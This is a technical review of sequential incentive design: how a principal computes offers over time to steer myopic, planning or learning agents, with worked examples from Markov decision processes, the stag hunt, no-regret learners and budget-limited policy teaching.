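# Sequences of incentives that steer a learning agent: how they are computed and where they fail

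## A principal, an agent and a sequence of offers

Sequential incentive design is the study of how one party, the principal, can offer rewards over time to steer another party, the agent, towards the principal's goal when the principal cannot give the agent orders. The agent chooses its actions for its own reward, and the principal can only add to that reward. Examples of principals include electric utilities that pay households to cut consumption at peak hours and ride-sharing platforms that pay drivers a weekly bonus for accepting fares.

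Both examples come from *A Perspective on Incentive Design* (Ratliff, Dong and colleagues, 2019), a review that traces the subject to economics, control theory and machine learning. Economists mostly assumed that the principal knows a good deal in advance, control theorists added systems that change over time, and machine-learning researchers let the principal start with almost no knowledge but could then give only very cautious guarantees. The same problem now arises with software agents. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one principal pays several autonomous planners at once and tries to bring them close to its goal without overspending.

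### A retailer with four products

*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (Savas, Gupta and Topcu, 2020) gives the example of an online retailer that wants to sell four products to one customer over four visits. The customer buys at most one product per visit and buys nothing without a discount. The discount needed depends on what the customer already owns (a video game appeals more to someone who has the console). The retailer does not know which of three patterns of taste the customer has.

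The computed plan starts with a discount of slightly more than one unit on product 1 alone, which is enough to persuade all three kinds of customer to buy it. Product 1 goes first because none of them cares much about it, and it would be harder to sell once they had spent money on the others. On the second visit the retailer discounts the three remaining products by the same amount and lets the customer pick. A customer who associates product 1 with product 2 takes product 2, and one who associates it with product 3 takes product 3. On the third visit the retailer again needs to discount only one product, which depends on the customer's earlier choice.

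Savas and colleagues model the customer's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a transition function $P(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here a state is the set of products the customer owns, so there are 16 states, and the actions are to buy one of the missing products or to buy nothing. Every transition in this example is certain, but the model also allows for chance. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. A reward function $R(s,a)$ represents the agent's tastes by assigning a number to each action in each state.

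An offer is the extra reward that the principal announces for an action in one round. It becomes a payment only if the agent takes that action. On the second visit the retailer offers three discounts and pays for one of them, and this difference between offers and payments is important. An incentive sequence is a rule that fixes the offers for every round. In general, the offer $\delta_t(I_t,a)$ for action $a$ in round $t$ may depend on the whole history $I_t$ of states, offers and actions so far. In a stationary sequence, the offers depend only on the current state. The retailer's plan is stationary because its discounts change from visit to visit only when what the customer owns changes.

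### What "aligning" the agent means

The principal always announces its rule first, then the agent responds, and the principal pays what it promised. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) stresses that the principal commits to a map from actions to payments before it sees any action, much as an engineer chooses a feedback controller before switching on the machine.

Ratliff and colleagues would call the agent aligned when the action that is best for the agent, counting the payments, is also the one the principal prefers. The natural extension to an agent that learns is to call it aligned when the behaviour it learns meets the principal's goal. This is a modest sense of the word because it does not require the agent's own reward function to change. The customer who buys four products at a discount may still prefer to buy none at full price.

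Three questions recur in the literature: whether any incentive sequence brings about the behaviour the principal wants, what the least it can cost is, and whether anyone can compute it in a reasonable time. The answers often differ for the same problem. In the model of Savas and colleagues, a sequence that works always exists and is quick to find: the principal picks a good route to the target and, at each step, offers enough to satisfy the most demanding customer type. But they prove that finding the cheapest sequence is PSPACE-hard when offers may depend on the history and the agent's type is hidden. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it runs. Nobody expects a fast general method for such problems.

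### Agents that work out their best response

Answers also depend on what the agent does with an offer, and here the literature splits into roughly three camps. The oldest assumption is that the agent knows its own rewards and simply picks the best action. Savas and colleagues mostly use the short-sighted version, a myopic agent, which in round $t$ chooses

$$a_t \in \arg\max_a \left[ R(s_t,a) + \delta_t(I_t,a) \right].$$

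This explains the "slightly more than one unit" in the retailer's plan. If a purchase is worth −1 to the customer and doing nothing is worth 0, a discount of exactly 1 leaves the customer indifferent, and Savas and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent does whatever suits the principal least. The offer must therefore exceed the gap, by however little. (The amount needed to make one action the unique best choice is its cost of control.)

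An agent may also look ahead and pick the policy with the highest value, including payments. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s_0$ as the expected sum of the rewards it collects, $V_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$. Savas and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which the agent plans in blocks of $N$ rounds, and show that the principal's computation gets no easier.

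The incentive a principal has to offer can depend on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose a driver decides each evening whether to stay put, which is worth 0, or to drive across town, which costs 1 but leads to a fare worth 2. A myopic driver considers only the immediate cost, so the principal has to offer a little over 1 every evening it wants the driver to make the trip. A driver who plans two steps ahead expects a net gain of 1 and makes the trip without an offer.

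### Agents that learn by a known rule

Suppose instead that the driver has never been across town and learns from experience. A standard model of such learning is Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run worth of each action in each state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the learner sets

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right).$$

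The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ controls how much future rewards count. The reward $r$ includes any payment the agent earns.

Suppose $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$, all estimates start at zero, and the driver tries the trip on the first evening. With no offer, the trip yields −1 and leads to a place whose estimated value is still zero, so the estimate for driving falls to $0.5\times(-1)=-0.5$. The fare then yields 2, and the estimate for taking it rises to 1. But a driver who always picks the action with the higher estimate will never make the trip again, because staying is worth 0. The driver therefore never learns that the trip's true long-run value is $-1+0.9\times 2=0.8$.

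Now let the principal offer 1.2 for the trip on the first two evenings and nothing afterwards:

- First evening: the trip yields $-1+1.2=0.2$, and its estimate becomes $0.5\times 0.2=0.1$. The estimate for the fare becomes 1.
- Second evening: the target is $0.2+0.9\times 1=1.1$, and the estimate for the trip rises to $0.1+0.5\times(1.1-0.1)=0.6$. The estimate for the fare becomes 1.5.
- Third evening, no offer: the target is $-1+0.9\times 1.5=0.35$, and the estimate for the trip slips to 0.475.

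The estimate then stays above zero and settles towards 0.8. Two payments, 2.4 in total, were enough because the principal only had to get the driver past a bad first impression. A driver who kept experimenting would have reached an estimate just above zero after the third unpaid trip. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states more generally that Q-learning with a table of estimates converges to the true values if, among other conditions, the learner explores enough and its learning rate decays. The example is favourable to the principal because the trip is a good deal in the long run. If it were a bad one, the estimate would have fallen back below zero some time after the payments stopped.

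A principal who knows $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and the current estimates can use the rule to compute what each offer will do.

### The stag hunt

Steering gets harder when several agents learn at once, because each one's best action depends on what the others do. The usual test case is the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose between hunting a stag together (H) and the safe option of gathering alone (G). *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

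| | H | G |
|---|---|---|
| H | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| G | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Without randomisation, this game has two, (H,H) and (G,G). A player who switches alone drops from 5 to 4 at (H,H) and from 2 to 0 at (G,G). Both players prefer (H,H), but neither can reach it from (G,G) by switching alone. An action is dominant if it is best whatever the others do. The stag hunt has no dominant action, since H is the best reply to H and G is the best reply to G.

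If the other player hunts with probability $p$, then H earns $5p$ on average and G earns $4p+2(1-p)=2+2p$, so hunting is better only when $p$ exceeds 2/3. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so assigns probability one half to hunting, should gather.

Learners fall into the same trap, as the Hedge rule (also known as multiplicative weights) makes easy to see. In the form that *Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade against a Smooth Adversary* (2026) uses, the learner plays each action with probability proportional to a weight

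$$w_t(a)=\exp\left(\eta \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} r_s(a)\right),$$

where $r_s(a)$ is what action $a$ earned, or would have earned, in round $s$, and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Actions with a good record gain weight exponentially.

If both players follow this rule with $\eta=1$, start at even odds, and update on average payoffs, H is worth 2.5 and G is worth 3 in the first round. The weight of H relative to G is then $e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$, which puts the probability of hunting at 0.38. Because each player's partner now hunts less often, H is worth 1.89 and G 2.76. G's advantage has grown, and the probability of hunting drops to 0.20. One more round takes it to 0.06.

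A temporary offer reverses this. Suppose the principal adds 1 to both players' payoffs for H in the first two rounds and then stops.

| Probability of hunting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offers | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Offer of 1 for H in rounds 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

By the third round both players are past the 2/3 mark, and from there their own payoffs are enough to lead them to (H,H). The principal has paid each of them about 1.1 on average.

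The learners' starting point determines the outcome in this game, and more starting points lead to gathering than to hunting. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric game as the one that learners reach from the larger set of starting points. With the payoffs Huang and colleagues use, this equilibrium is (G,G), and they note that learners typically select it.

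Experiments with artificial learners mostly show the same result. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), pairs of agents that trained together but learned independently did not learn to hunt together in any run. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) found the same tendency in policy-gradient learners, which adjust their behaviour in the direction that raises their expected reward. The worse it is to hunt alone, the less often these learners end up hunting together.

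This is only a tendency, though. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) varied how risk-averse the learners were in a stag hunt that unfolds over many steps. The bolder learners coordinated on the stag and earned team returns near 60, while the most cautious settled for hare and earned about 20. But the bold pairs' returns fell sharply when a partner's play became noisy, whereas the cautious pairs' returns hardly changed.

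### Agents known only to have no regret

A principal may not know the learning rule. The third kind of assumption asks for much less, namely that the agent does not do badly in hindsight. The agent's regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\text{Reg}_T=\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t),$$

the gap between what the best single action would have earned over all rounds and what the agent's actual choices $a_t$ earned. The rewards $r_t$ include the principal's offers. A no-regret learner is one for which $\text{Reg}_T/T$ goes to zero, whatever the sequence of rewards.

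Hedge is a no-regret algorithm when its learning rate is tuned to the number of rounds. *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) gives the standard regret bound of $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ for $N$ actions over $T$ rounds. For two actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound is about 59 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.006 per round.

A player can have low regret and still earn much less than it would if both players cooperated. In the unassisted stag hunt above, each player earns about 7.3 over the first three rounds. Gathering every time would have earned about 8.2, so the regret is only 0.86, and each further round adds less. Three rounds of joint hunting would have earned each player 15. Regret does not include that loss, because it compares a player's choices with its alternatives while holding the other player's behaviour fixed. Two learners can therefore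 play (G,G) for ever with zero regret. *Hedging in games* (2020) also sets out a stricter measure, swap regret, which is the most a player could have gained by applying one fixed replacement rule to its past play, such as hunting every time it gathered. Swap regret is also zero when both players always gather.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, rely on this assumption alone. Their principal knows the game and an upper bound on each player's regret, but not how the players choose their actions. A method that works under these conditions works for every no-regret algorithm, including those that are as hard to steer as the bound allows.

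Huang and colleagues object that the assumption of low regret is stronger than it looks. To guarantee low regret, a learner generally has to process its whole history carefully, and there is good evidence that people rely too heavily on recent experience. Huang and colleagues instead study Markovian learners, whose next policy depends only on the current policy and the rewards they now face. One of their main examples, natural policy gradient, multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of how much better than average the action is. In a one-shot game such as the stag hunt, this is the Hedge update with a fixed learning rate, so the low-regret and Markovian families overlap. Neither family contains the other, and a guarantee proved for one does not carry over to the other.

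### Why the money has to be limited

Zhang and colleagues point out that a principal with an unlimited budget can get any outcome, whether or not it is an equilibrium, by paying the players to produce it. In the stag hunt, an offer of 2.1 for H makes hunting dominant, because hunting then earns 7.1 rather than 4 if the other player hunts, and 2.1 rather than 2 if the other gathers. Any no-regret learner must then learn to hunt, but the principal keeps paying 2.1 to each player in every round.

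The principal can still make hunting dominant at a fraction of the cost by promising each player 2.1 for hunting when the other gathers, but only 0.1 when the other also hunts. Hunting then pays more than gathering, by 1.1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Once both players hunt, the principal pays each of them only the 0.1 per round.

The problem becomes interesting when the principal faces a limit on its total payments or on its payment in any one round, or wants to spend as little as possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough to steer no-regret learners over an arbitrarily long run. They also prove that a total that grows more slowly than the number of rounds can be enough, in which case the average payment per round shrinks towards zero.

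Offers have some limits that a larger budget cannot remove. They change the agent's preferences but not the transition probabilities of the MDP, so Savas and colleagues require only that the agent reach the target with the highest probability the environment allows. A Q-learner also responds to the rewards it has received, so an offer of any size has no effect if the agent never tries the action that carries it.

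## The cheapest offers when the agent's preferences are known

A principal who knows the agent's reward function can compute the smallest offer that changes each choice, then look for the cheapest sequence of choices. *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives* (Savas, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) does this for an agent that plans a fixed number of steps at a time, assuming the principal also knows that number. The computing time then grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP, which nobody expects when the agent's type is hidden.

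### What one action costs

For a myopic agent, the cost of control of action $a$ in state $s$ is the gap in immediate reward between $a$ and the best action available, plus a small margin $\epsilon>0$:

$$\phi(s,a)=\max_{a'}R(s,a')-R(s,a)+\epsilon.$$

If the agent already likes $a$ best, the formula gives just $\epsilon$.

An agent that plans $N$ steps ahead compares whole plans, so the principal has to work backwards from the end of the plan. Let $\bar V_n(s)$ be the most the agent can expect to earn without any offers from step $n$ to the end of its plan, if it is in state $s$. Let $\bar Q_n(s,a)$ be what it expects if it takes action $a$ at step $n$ and then does its best. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so $\bar V_{N+1}(s)=0$. For every earlier step,

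$$\bar Q_n(s,a)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bar V_{n+1}(s'),\qquad \bar V_n(s)=\max_a\bar Q_n(s,a).$$

The cost of control at step $n$ is $\phi_n(s,a)=\bar V_n(s)-\bar Q_n(s,a)+\epsilon$. With $N=1$ this is the myopic formula again.

Suppose the driver who can stay put for 0, or cross town at a cost of 1 for a fare worth 2, plans two steps at a time. At the second step of a plan, the fare would come too late to count, so driving is worth −1 and staying 0. At the first step the fare falls within the plan, so driving is worth $-1+2=1$ and staying is still worth 0. That gives these prices:

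| | First step of the plan | Second step of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Drive across town | $\epsilon$ | $1+\epsilon$ |
| Stay put | $1+\epsilon$ | $\epsilon$ |

A principal who wants the trip should ask for it at the start of a plan, when a near-zero offer is enough. The agent's rewards do not change over time, so the same offers are enough at the same points in every new plan.

The recursion ignores later offers, although an agent that plans ahead takes them into account. The resulting offers still work because each one only makes up the value the agent would lose by taking the intended action, plus $\epsilon$. An agent that accepts every offer therefore does better than its best plan without offers by only $\epsilon$ per remaining step. This gain is the same whatever state the agent reaches, so later offers don't affect its choice between two actions now.

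The principal needs the right horizon $N$. If it mistakes a myopic driver for one who plans two steps, it offers $\epsilon$ for the trip and the driver stays put. Savas and colleagues argue that a principal can often know or observe the horizon, since a manufacturer, for instance, usually maximises profit by the end of the fiscal year. They leave unknown horizons to future work.

### Why there is no exact minimum

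The myopic driver needs an offer of more than 1. Offers of 1.1, 1.01 and 1.001 all work, but there is no smallest number above 1. Savas and colleagues point out in their 2020 paper that the set of offers that work need not contain its lower limit, so there may be no cheapest incentive sequence.

The principal can still get as close to the unattainable minimum as it likes. To spend at most $\tau$ more than that minimum, it sets $\epsilon$ to $\tau$ divided by the expected number of payments on the cheapest route. For example, if the route has ten paid steps and $\tau$ is 0.01, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 is enough.

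All this follows from a pessimistic assumption about ties. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) assume instead that an indifferent agent does what the principal likes best. Under that assumption, every policy the principal can bring about has an exact cheapest set of offers. The choice of assumption matters little in practice. They show that if the agent can never return to a state it has left, a tiny extra offer for each wanted action makes the optimistic assumption unnecessary.

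### From prices to offers

When the goal is simply to reach a target, the method of Savas and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Find the target states and the dead ends, which are the states from which no policy can reach the target. A graph search does this quickly. Only the remaining states need offers.
2. Compute the cost of control for every action in those states. For an agent that plans $N$ steps, count each state once for each step of the plan, because prices differ between steps. This makes the MDP $N$ times as large.
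3. Compute $x^*$, the highest probability with which any policy reaches the target.
4. Solve a linear program for the lowest expected bill (the cost program).
5. Solve another linear program for the quickest policy with that bill (the time program).
6. Read off the offers.

The variables of the cost program are the numbers $\lambda(s,a)$, the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $r(s,a)$ be the probability that the action leads straight to the target. The program is

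$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,r(s,a)=x^*$$

and, for every state $s$ that is neither a target nor a dead end,

$$\sum_a\lambda(s,a)-\sum_{s',a}P(s',a,s)\,\lambda(s',a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the agent starts in } s,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The sum to be minimised is the principal's expected payment. The condition with $x^*$ requires the agent to reach the target with the highest possible probability, so the principal cannot save money by accepting a lower one. The last condition requires the agent to leave each state as often as it enters it, counting the start as one entry. The sum and the conditions are all linear in $\lambda$, and standard software can solve such programs even when they are large.

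The time program prevents endless loops. Savas and colleagues give an example with three states in a row. The agent moves from $s_0$ to $s_1$ for free. From $s_1$ it can go back for free or move on to the target $s_2$ at a price of 1. The cost program may return a solution in which the agent goes back once before moving on, since the detour is free. Both actions in $s_1$ then have a positive $\lambda$. If the principal picks the action that goes back and makes that offer every time, the agent loops between $s_0$ and $s_1$ forever.

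To prevent this, the time program holds the expected bill at its minimum and minimises the total number of steps, $\sum\lambda(s,a)$. In the example the detour takes the total from two steps to four, so it drops out. After that, the principal can choose any action with a positive $\lambda$ in each state. If such an action were certain to bring the agent back to where it was, removing it would have shortened the route. (A positive margin already puts a small price on every detour, but possibly one so small that a numerical solver overlooks it.)

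In each state, the principal offers the cost of control for the chosen action and nothing for the others. It keeps these offers in place until the agent reaches the target or a dead end, and then drops them all to zero.

### An unreliable action can be cheaper

For example, a myopic agent might start in a state with three actions. Staying has a reward of 0. Action A has a reward of −1 and always reaches the target. Action B has a reward of −0.4 and reaches the target half the time; otherwise the agent returns to the starting state and can try again.

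Both policies eventually reach the target with probability 1, so $x^*=1$. The two conditions of the cost program both reduce to $\lambda_A+\tfrac12\lambda_B=1$ here, so the agent must take A once, B twice on average, or some mixture of the two.

| | Offer | Expected number of tries | Expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | $1+\epsilon$ | 1 | $1+\epsilon$ |
| Action B | $0.4+\epsilon$ | 2 | $0.8+2\epsilon$ |

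With a margin of $\epsilon = 0.01$, A costs 1.01 and B costs 0.82. B, the less reliable action, is cheaper for any margin below 0.2. In a case like this one, the principal should divide each offer by the action's chance of success and compare the results. If B worked only a third of the time, it would cost $1.2+3\epsilon$ and A would be cheaper.

The example depends on the agent being able to try again. If a failed attempt at B led to a dead end, B would reach the target with probability at most one half, and the condition with $x^*$ would exclude it at any price. B is also slow, taking two rounds on average, but the principal's objective does not account for speed.

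Offering rewards for both actions at once can be expensive. Savas and colleagues consider a variant in which A and B both pay −1 and the principal offers 2 for each. Each action is then worth 1 to the agent, so the agent is indifferent between them. If it breaks the tie in the way that costs the principal most, it chooses B and collects 2 on each try. The principal's expected cost is then 4, compared with 2 if the agent had chosen A.

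In a larger example, the cheapest route was again not the shortest. Savas and colleagues placed a myopic agent in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid and drew its reward for each move at random from 0 to 9. Without offers, the agent moved back and forth between two cells forever. The shortest route to the top right corner took 8 moves and would have cost the principal 12. Solving the linear programs gave a route of 10 moves that cost 9 (plus ten margins), a saving of 25%.

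### Goals that involve an order

The principal often cares about more than the final state. For example, it may want a robot to visit one place before another. Savas and colleagues write such goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. They use the part that describes tasks an agent can complete in a finite number of steps. The symbol $\Diamond$ means "eventually" and $\wedge$ means "and", so $\Diamond(B\wedge\Diamond C)$ means that the agent eventually visits B and, at that time or later, visits C.

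The linear programs only handle goals of the form "reach a target", so the order must be part of the state. Any formula of this kind has a matching finite automaton, which records how much of the task the agent has completed. For "B, then C" the automaton needs three memory states: nothing done, B done, and both done. The principal pairs each state of the MDP with each memory state and takes as its target the pairs in which the task is complete. It then prices actions and solves the two programs as before.

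In one simulation, the agent plans four moves at a time on a grid and earns 2 for entering the top left cell and 5 for entering the top right one. The principal wants it to visit A, then B, then C. The computed sequence costs only $2+13\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the margin. The principal pays $2+\epsilon$ for the first move and $\epsilon$ for each of the other twelve. On the third move, it pays the agent to push against the edge of the grid and stay where it is. This delay ensures that the agent's next plan starts in a cell from which it cannot collect either reward within four moves. All its options are then worth the same to it, so a payment of $\epsilon$ is enough to decide between them. A principal that knows how far ahead the agent plans can therefore save a lot of money by timing its requests.

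### When the principal can keep its goal to itself

An agent might refuse the offers if it knew their purpose, perhaps because the principal is an adversary. Can the principal still achieve its goal without stating it?

If every action has only one possible outcome, the principal knows in advance where the agent will be at each step and how much of the task it will have completed. It can therefore announce a timetable of offers, each tied to an action, a place and a step, without mentioning the goal. Offers to a myopic agent don't need to mention the goal either, even if outcomes are random, because the principal can watch what happens and adjust the next offer.

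Choosing offers is harder when outcomes are random and the agent plans several steps ahead, because the principal must then announce several rounds of offers before it knows the outcomes. Savas and colleagues give an example with four places: the start, B, C and a trap. The principal wants the agent to visit B and then C. From the start, action $a_1$ leads to B with probability 0.4, to the trap with probability 0.4, and leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.2. From B the agent returns to the start. Action $a_2$ leads from the start to C, where the agent stays. Under the best policy, the agent takes $a_1$ until it has visited B, then takes $a_2$ when it returns to the start. This works half the time, since $a_1$ is equally likely to lead to B and to the trap.

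If the agent instead plans three steps at a time, it may be at the start at the third step for either of two reasons. With probability 0.4 it has been to B and come back, and the principal wants it to take $a_2$. With probability 0.04 it has tried $a_1$ twice without leaving the start, and the principal wants it to take $a_1$ again. An offer that depends only on the place and the step cannot treat these cases differently. If the principal offers a reward for $a_2$, some agents go to C without having seen B. If it offers one for $a_1$, agents that have been to B risk the trap again. Either way the chance of success falls below one half. To keep it at one half, the principal has to say that $a_2$ earns a reward only after a visit to B, which reveals the goal.

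This kind of secrecy is limited: the principal doesn't have to state its goal, but an agent may well guess it from where the offers lead. The agents in this model never make such inferences and never turn down a profitable offer.

### A fixed budget makes the problem hard

So far the principal has had one target and has paid whatever it took to reach it, but many principals have a fixed budget and want the most valuable behavior it can buy. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) gives the example of a child who walks from school to the park and stays there. The parents want the child to come straight home, but in most simulated cases they can only afford offers that bring the child home after a stop at the park.

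The difficult part is deciding which behaviour to pay for. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) showed that a linear program finds the cheapest offers once the principal has settled on a policy. Choosing the best policy the principal can afford is NP-hard even when it knows the agent's rewards exactly, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

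The proof uses the Knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem. There are $n$ items, each with a value $v_i$ and a weight $c_i$, and a bag that holds a total weight of $C$. The task is to choose the items with the highest total value that fit. Ben-Porat and colleagues translate any such problem into a problem about incentives:

- From the initial state, chance sends the agent to one of $n$ rooms with equal probability.
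- In room $i$ the agent can go left or right. Right gives nothing to anyone. Left costs the agent $c_i$ and is worth $v_i$ to the principal.
- The principal must fix all its offers in advance, and they may not add up to more than $C$.

The agent goes left in room $i$ exactly when the offer there is at least $c_i$, because the model breaks ties in the principal's favor. The principal's expected gain is therefore $1/n$ times the total value of the rooms where its offers make the agent go left. A method that always found the best offers would also find the best way to pack the bag.

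The obvious rule of buying the room with the most value per unit of money first can fail. Suppose the budget is 10 and there are three rooms. The first costs 6 and is worth 10, and the other two each cost 5 and are worth 8. A principal that follows the rule buys the first room and has 4 left, which is not enough for another. Its expected gain is 10/3, while buying the other two rooms would have used the whole budget and given an expected gain of 16/3.

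In this example the principal never pays more than 5, because the agent enters only one room. Ben-Porat and colleagues limit the sum of the offers, whether or not the agent collects them. Where the agent can return to a state, the expected payment can exceed that sum. The offer of 0.4 for action B above would use only 0.4 of such a budget, although the principal expects to pay 0.8.

The problem is still hard when payments are counted differently. Zhang and Parkes limit the expected payments, discounting later ones, and they also reduce Knapsack to their problem. In their reduction, the agent meets the items one at a time along a single route and takes or leaves each.

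Ben-Porat and colleagues also explain why standard numerical optimisation helps little here. If an action leaves the agent 1 worse off, the agent won't take it for an offer of 0.999 but will for an offer of 1. A method that improves offers in small steps therefore gets no signal until an offer happens to reach 1.

### Approximate solutions under a budget

Knapsack is one of the easier NP-hard problems, because rounding the numbers makes it tractable with only a small loss in solution quality. Ben-Porat and colleagues apply the same idea to two classes of MDP. They assume that the principal knows both reward functions and the transition probabilities, that the agent responds optimally, and that the process ends after a fixed number of steps $H$.

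Their algorithm STAR handles stochastic trees, in which outcomes may be random but only one path leads to each state. Like the earlier backward recursion, it relies on the fact that when the principal offers no more than it must, the agent is exactly as well off in every state as without offers. The price $\phi(s,a)$ of changing a choice (now without the margin) therefore doesn't depend on what the principal offers further down the tree.

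STAR divides the budget into small units and works from the leaves to the root. For each state $s$ and each possible budget $b$, it computes the most that the principal can gain from there on:

$$U(s,b)=\max_a\left[R^P(s,a)+\max_{b_1+\dots+b_k\,\le\, b-\phi(s,a)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}P(s,a,s_i)\,U(s_i,b_i)\right].$$

Here $R^P$ is the principal's own reward, and $s_1,\dots,s_k$ are the possible next states. The principal pays for action $a$ out of the budget $b$ and divides the rest optimally among the branches. The only source of error is that the algorithm rounds prices to whole units.

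If the principal may spend $B(1+\alpha)$, it is guaranteed to gain at least as much as the best possible plan with budget $B$ would bring. It can choose $\alpha$ as small as it likes, but the running time is proportional to $|A|\,|S|\,k\,(|S|/\alpha)^3$, where $|A|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of actions and states. Halving the permitted overspend therefore multiplies the running time by eight. With 100 states and an overspend of 5%, a unit is one two-thousandth of the budget.

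If several paths can lead to the same state, STAR fails, because each path might assign that state a different share of the budget. Ben-Porat and colleagues handle such cases with another algorithm, DFAR, which requires every action to have only one possible outcome. A policy then fits within the budget $B$ exactly when, before offers, it leaves the agent at most $B$ worse off than the agent's favourite policy. In a small example, the agent's favourite path gives the agent 8 and the principal 2. Another path gives them 7 and 3.5, and the principal's favourite gives them 6 and 5. A budget of 1 is enough to get the agent to take the path worth 3.5 to the principal, and a budget of 2 is enough for the one worth 5.

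DFAR works backwards from the last step and lists, for each state, the pairs of total rewards that the agent and principal can reach. It discards every pair that is no better for either side than some other pair. At the start state, it picks the pair that is best for the principal among those that pass the test. If all rewards are multiples of some step $\delta$, the lists stay short and the result is exactly optimal. Otherwise the algorithm rounds the rewards, and the principal may need a budget of $B+H\delta$ to come within $H\delta$ of the best gain possible with budget $B$. With $H=5$ and $\delta=0.01$, the extra budget and the lost gain are each at most 0.05.

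Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random problems with five layers of ten states and ten actions in each state. Averaged over the problems, the results always lay between the guaranteed minimum and the true optimum, and they approached the optimum as the rounding became finer. With no budget the principal earned 2.5 on average, the same as the average total of five random draws between 0 and 1. The test confirms the algorithm's accuracy but shows little about how much the principal gains from a budget in practice, because they drew the principal's and the agent's rewards independently, and real interests may conflict much more or much less.

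Ben-Porat and colleagues show that the extra budget in these guarantees is unnecessary if the agent is willing to give up a small fixed amount to help the principal. A version of STAR then achieves the best gain for $B$ within the original budget.

Many MDPs belong to neither class, because their outcomes are random and their paths merge. Zhang and Parkes wrote the general problem as a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent takes each action in each state. Solving it on a 2008 desktop computer took about 20 seconds with 16 states and four to seven minutes with 20 states. Faster computers can now solve larger problems, but the solving time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of states.

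## When the agent's preferences are unknown

A principal who does not know the agent's reward function can offer enough to persuade any agent it might be facing, or start low and learn from the agent's responses how much to offer. Learning is often much cheaper, but the best plan is hard to compute, and an agent that looks ahead can exploit this approach.

### The behaviour modification problem

Savas and colleagues assume that the agent's type $\theta$ belongs to a finite set $\Theta$ and that each type has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The principal knows all these functions but not which one is the agent's. A retailer, for example, might get these functions by sorting past customers into groups. The agent is myopic and its type never changes.

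The principal wants the agent to reach the target with the highest possible probability, whatever its type, and wants to keep the worst-case bill as low as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \delta_t(I_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\theta\right].$$

The minimum is taken over all incentive sequences that lead every type to the target with that probability. Savas and colleagues call this the behaviour modification problem. The problem does not include probabilities for the types, so a type that describes one customer in a thousand counts as much as one that describes half of them.

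The easy solution is to pick a good route and offer the most demanding type's price at every step. If $\phi_\theta(s,a)$ is the cost of control for type $\theta$, this price is

$$C(s,a)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\phi_\theta(s,a).$$

The principal often pays too much this way, because it ignores everything the agent's behaviour reveals.

For example, suppose the agent has to take two steps to reach the target and can wait before each step at no cost. There are two types, which need different offers:

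| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 3 | 1 |
| Type B | 1 | 3 |

The easy solution offers 3 for each step, plus a small margin $\epsilon$, and costs $6+2\epsilon$. No stationary sequence can get both types through both steps for less than 6, because type A waits forever if the offer for the first step is below 3, and type B waits forever if the offer for the second step is below 3.

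A principal that takes refusals into account pays less. It offers $1+\epsilon$ for the first step. If the agent is type B, it accepts, and the principal then offers $3+\epsilon$ for the second step. If the agent is type A, it refuses, so the principal raises the offer for the first step to $3+\epsilon$ and then offers only $1+\epsilon$ for the second. The principal pays a total of $4+2\epsilon$ in either case, the same as if it had known the type from the start, although type A's refusal delays it by one round.

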